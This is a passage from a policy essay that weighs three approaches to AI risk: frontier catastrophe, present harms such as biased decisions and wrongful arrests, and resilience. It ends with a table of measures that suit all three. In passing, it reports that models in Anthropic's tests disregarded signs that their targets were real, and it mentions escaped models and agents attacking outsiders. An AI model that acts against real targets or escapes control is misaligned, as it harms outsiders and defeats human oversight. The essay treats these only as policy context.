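Having few developers helps less than it seems to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which favours drastic action, describes developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem. A company that slows down bears the whole loss of business, while everyone shares the benefit. The laboratories showed that they recognised the problem when they publicly supported a slower pace in September, but the industry was soon divided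 over whether to coordinate at all. Control also weakens as downloadable models catch up, which they tend to do within months, and biological design tools may never involve a frontier laboratory.

Critics can add that a large enough imagined disaster will outrank any other risk, however weak the evidence for it. Defenders reply that refusing to estimate the probability doesn't avoid the choice, since a government that spends nothing on a risk has in effect treated it as negligible. The defenders are right, but their argument justifies only some spending on catastrophic risk. The case for spending is strongest for work that nobody else can do, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities before their release.

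### Present harms first

Another view is that harms already happening should come first because they are certain and often fall on people with little power. One member of the Delphi panel chose biased decisions, polluted information and scams as the most worrying risks because they were already happening and didn't depend on speculative breakthroughs. A second member argued that the people affected by AI decisions lack the power to reduce the risk themselves, so giving them responsibility for it would only add to the harm.

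The calculation can include a weight for concern about people with little power. If each of the 5,000 certain deaths counts double because the victims could not protect themselves, the break-even chance of 10 million deaths rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. A weight of ten would raise it to 0.5%. These are large moral adjustments, but they matter less than the disagreement between the tournament's experts and superforecasters, whose figures for 2030 differ by a factor of 35. People with little power would probably also suffer most in a catastrophe, so the weight may apply to both sides of the comparison.

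A more practical advantage of working on certain harms is that people can learn from the results. A police force that requires independent evidence before arresting someone on a face match can check whether wrongful arrests fall, but nobody can check in the same way whether a safety policy prevented an extinction. Present harms are often easy to reduce as well, as with the wrongful arrests that a basic check could have prevented.

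Events in 2026 show why advocates of this view are impatient. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027 but kept its rules for the largest models in force. Gas turbines for a frontier developer's data centre polluted the air of a mostly Black area whose residents largely had no say. But a Kentucky judge's ruling against arrests based only on a face match showed that ordinary law can deal with some of these harms.

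The main weakness of prioritizing present harms is that it offers no guidance on preparing for something unprecedented. A policy that requires recorded victims would do nothing about an engineered pandemic until people had died in one. AI's role in present harms can also be uncertain. Nobody knows how much of the Dutch benefits scandal or the gap in white-collar jobs is due to AI.

### Resilience

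In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject starting policy from a ranking of imagined futures. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They expect three stages to slow the spread of AI: inventing methods, developing useful products, and deciding to adopt them. They therefore reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable than people.

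"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. It also calls on governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. It argues that drastic measures would do serious damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since the main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality. For example, strict limits on who may build advanced AI could leave more power with the few companies that already do.

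Building resilience depends less than the other approaches on estimating the probability of catastrophe, because a hospital needs working backups whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an escaped model. Bengio and colleagues favor resilience because they expect other safeguards to fail some of the time. The UK register similarly supports planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of power or water. Its 2026 edition added "digital resilience failure" as a risk after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024.

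Resilience has limits, because society can't recover from extinction and might not have time to prepare for a fast change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are describing what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. But catastrophic risk lies mostly in outcomes far from the median, so someone could accept their forecast and still want protection in case it is wrong. Resilience may also put the burden on the wrong people. If every school and clinic has to defend itself against new models, organisations with few resources have to deal with a danger that the developers created.

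The evidence from 2026 for the view of AI as a normal technology is mixed. The failure to isolate Anthropic's tests from the internet fits that view, since it was an ordinary engineering mistake with an ordinary remedy. It fits less well that the models disregarded signs that their targets were real. Adoption has also been quick. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. This doesn't refute the prediction of slow economic change, because people can use AI every week without industries reorganising around it.

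In April 2026, British ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre warned business leaders that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (IT Security Guru, *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk*, 2026). This is a reason to strengthen defences quickly, and it shows that advances in frontier models can determine how soon everyone else must act.

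### Measures that suit all three

The three positions conflict over policy. Someone who prioritizes frontier models may want a slowdown or limits on downloadable models, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably consider drastic. Someone who prioritizes present harms may object if a legislature's only AI bill of the year addresses catastrophes. Other measures are worth taking on any of the three views.

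| Measure | Value for catastrophic risk | Value for present harms | Value for resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports with usage figures | Early signs of dangerous behaviour | Shows how often people are hurt, and who they are | Reduces uncertainty |
| Independent tests of both dangerous abilities and everyday failures | Finds dangers before release | Finds bias and bad advice before release | Gives defenders time to prepare |
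| Security repairs and manual backups for essential services | Limits the damage a model can do | Keeps services running for people who depend on them | Speeds recovery from any failure |
| Staff with the time and authority to stop a system | Can halt an agent that attacks outsiders | Can halt wrongful debts and arrests | Contains errors before they spread |

The case for including synthetic DNA order screening in the table is weaker. Screening is cheap and could help prevent a pandemic, but it does not help people AI is already harming.

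Incident reporting is probably the best place to start, because better data would help settle some of the disagreement about priorities. To be relevant to all three positions, the reports would have to cover near misses as well as injuries, and everyday systems as well as frontier models. Developers would also have to disclose how many people use a product, so that researchers could calculate incident rates. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires this, but a legislature could add it without deciding which risk is worst.
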